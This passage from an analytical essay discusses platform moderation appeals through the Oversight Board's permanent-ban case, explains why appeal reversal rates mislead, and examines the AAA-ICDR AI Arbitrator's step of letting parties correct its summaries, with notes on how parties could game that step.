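The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, considered a permanent ban for the first time in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) and upheld it. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had twice shown a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta itself referred the case to the Board, so readers can learn little from the decision about how Meta had treated an appeal from the account's owner.

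The evidence about appeals comes mainly from more than 750 public comments. Many people wrote that they couldn't appeal or never learned what they had done wrong, and some wrote that Meta had refused their appeal within moments. The Board calls these accounts anecdotal. People with a grievance were also more likely to comment, and some of them may have deserved their bans. The comments show that many users felt unheard, but they can't establish how many had valid complaints.

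The journalist also had trouble being heard. Meta didn't act on the threats until she complained to employees she knew, and it banned the account only after a second internal review. The Board points out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. A well-connected person could have used the same route for an unfounded complaint.

The Board set out principles for fairer appeals:

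- Users should be able to give written reasons, with continued access to Meta's explanation of the ban.
- Platforms should explore labels such as "it's satire", which tell the reviewer which exception to consider.
- Platforms should prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially when a single violation leads to a permanent ban.
- An appeal isn't effective if the platform runs the same information through the same automated process again.

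The labels would need checking, since anyone can claim to be a satirist. The last principle repeats the courts' rule about a different decision-maker and adds that new information can matter as much as a new reviewer.

The Board also found that Instagram had no penalty between blocking live broadcasts and a permanent ban. Before the ban, Meta had ten times blocked this account from broadcasting live, although the threats were in ordinary posts. Temporary suspensions would reduce the harm from a wrongful verdict while an appeal is under way. They would also give an unsure reviewer an alternative to fully restoring a dangerous account.

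### What reversal rates can show

Platforms and courts often report how many appeals succeed. This reversal rate is a poor measure of accuracy because, like a flip rate, it includes both corrections and new errors. It also depends on which verdicts people appeal.

The table shows three invented platforms, each of which reverses 30 of every 100 appealed decisions.

| Reviewer | Appealed decisions that were wrong | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Right decisions after review |
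|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Too strict | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Too lenient | 10 | 9 | 21 | 78 |

The lenient reviewer leaves fewer decisions right than before the appeals, when 90 of the 100 were right. The strict reviewer leaves half the errors in place. A reader who saw only the 30% figure couldn't tell these platforms apart.

The reversal rate can also differ from the error rate when users appeal selectively. Suppose 10% of a platform's 10,000 removals are wrong, half the wrongly treated users appeal, and 5% of the others do. A perfect reviewer would receive 950 appeals and reverse 500 of them, or 53%. If software made appealing so easy that everyone did it, the same reviewer would reverse 10%, even though the removals and the accuracy of the reviews had not changed.

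The Oversight Board's early record is an extreme case of selection. Users sent it more than a million appeals between October 2020 and December 2021, according to its first annual report. It decided 20 cases in 2021 and overturned Meta in 14. That 70% rate can't be Meta's overall error rate, because the Board deliberately picks difficult and important cases. Meta's own review of 130 shortlisted cases is more telling. Meta concluded that it had been wrong in 51 of them, although the Board had selected these cases too.

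In January 2025, Meta published an estimate of mistaken removals that doesn't depend on appeals. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that one or two out of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Even if accurate, this figure was an average over many kinds of content and predates the new AI tools.

A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret. Most American appeals fail, partly because appeal courts defer to findings they might not have made themselves. A simple count would also record two successful reversals for one of the influencers in Constantin's article, who got an account back, lost it again days later over copyright, and then got it back once more.

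To learn how accurate its appeal decisions are, a platform would need people who don't know the outcome to recheck a random sample of both the decisions it reversed and those it upheld. It would also need to recheck a sample of decisions that nobody appealed, since some people with good cases never appeal. The Oversight Board's list of figures that platforms should publish includes how many accounts they disable and under which rules, but not how many users appeal or win.

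### Correcting the judge before it decides

The American Arbitration Association and its international division, AAA-ICDR, offer an AI system that lets parties raise some objections before there is a verdict to defend. It handles construction disputes that involve two parties and only documents, and both parties must agree to use it. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG.

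AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure:

1. Each party submits its position, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law. The parties confirm that the summaries are right or edit them.
3. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
4. The AI analyses the key issues, and the arbitrator reviews its work and gives it feedback.
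5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues the final version.

Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes this as human review of the AI's reasoning. According to Mondaq's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived at Least in Some Cases*, the parties are consulted earlier because parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator didn't adequately understand their evidence or arguments.

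The same step could have prevented the dispute over line 3. Before marking the proof, the AI judge would have written that line 3 assumes k is even, and the student could have replied that the line says one of k and k + 1 is even. Anyone could check who was right by reading the line. At that point the judge would have no verdict to defend, and the student wouldn't know whether they needed to complain.

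Parties could still use the step to improve their case. A student who did write "k is even" might "correct" the summary so that it describes a sound proof. The judge must compare each correction with the original document and treat anything new as new evidence. Both parties in the arbitration service review the case summary, according to Dechert, another law firm. The opponent may therefore notice a misleading edit, but a student's exam has no opponent to do this.

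Checking the summary catches only misreadings. A judge can describe a contract accurately and still apply the wrong rule, and AAA-ICDR doesn't show the parties the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. Keeping the draft private stops parties from arguing with a provisional result, but it means only the arbitrator can find faults in the draft's reasoning. AAA-ICDR's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) makes the arbitrator responsible for detecting and correcting them. How well this works depends on how often arbitrators change a draft that is wrong, which the association's own figures (20–25% faster resolution and at least 35% lower costs) don't measure.

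The association also sells a simulator, powered by the same AI, that shows lawyers how an arbitrator might analyse their case before they file it. This could persuade a party with a weak case to settle. But a party could also run ten versions of its argument through the simulator and submit the one that did best. Neither the AI nor the arbitrator would have any information about the other nine.
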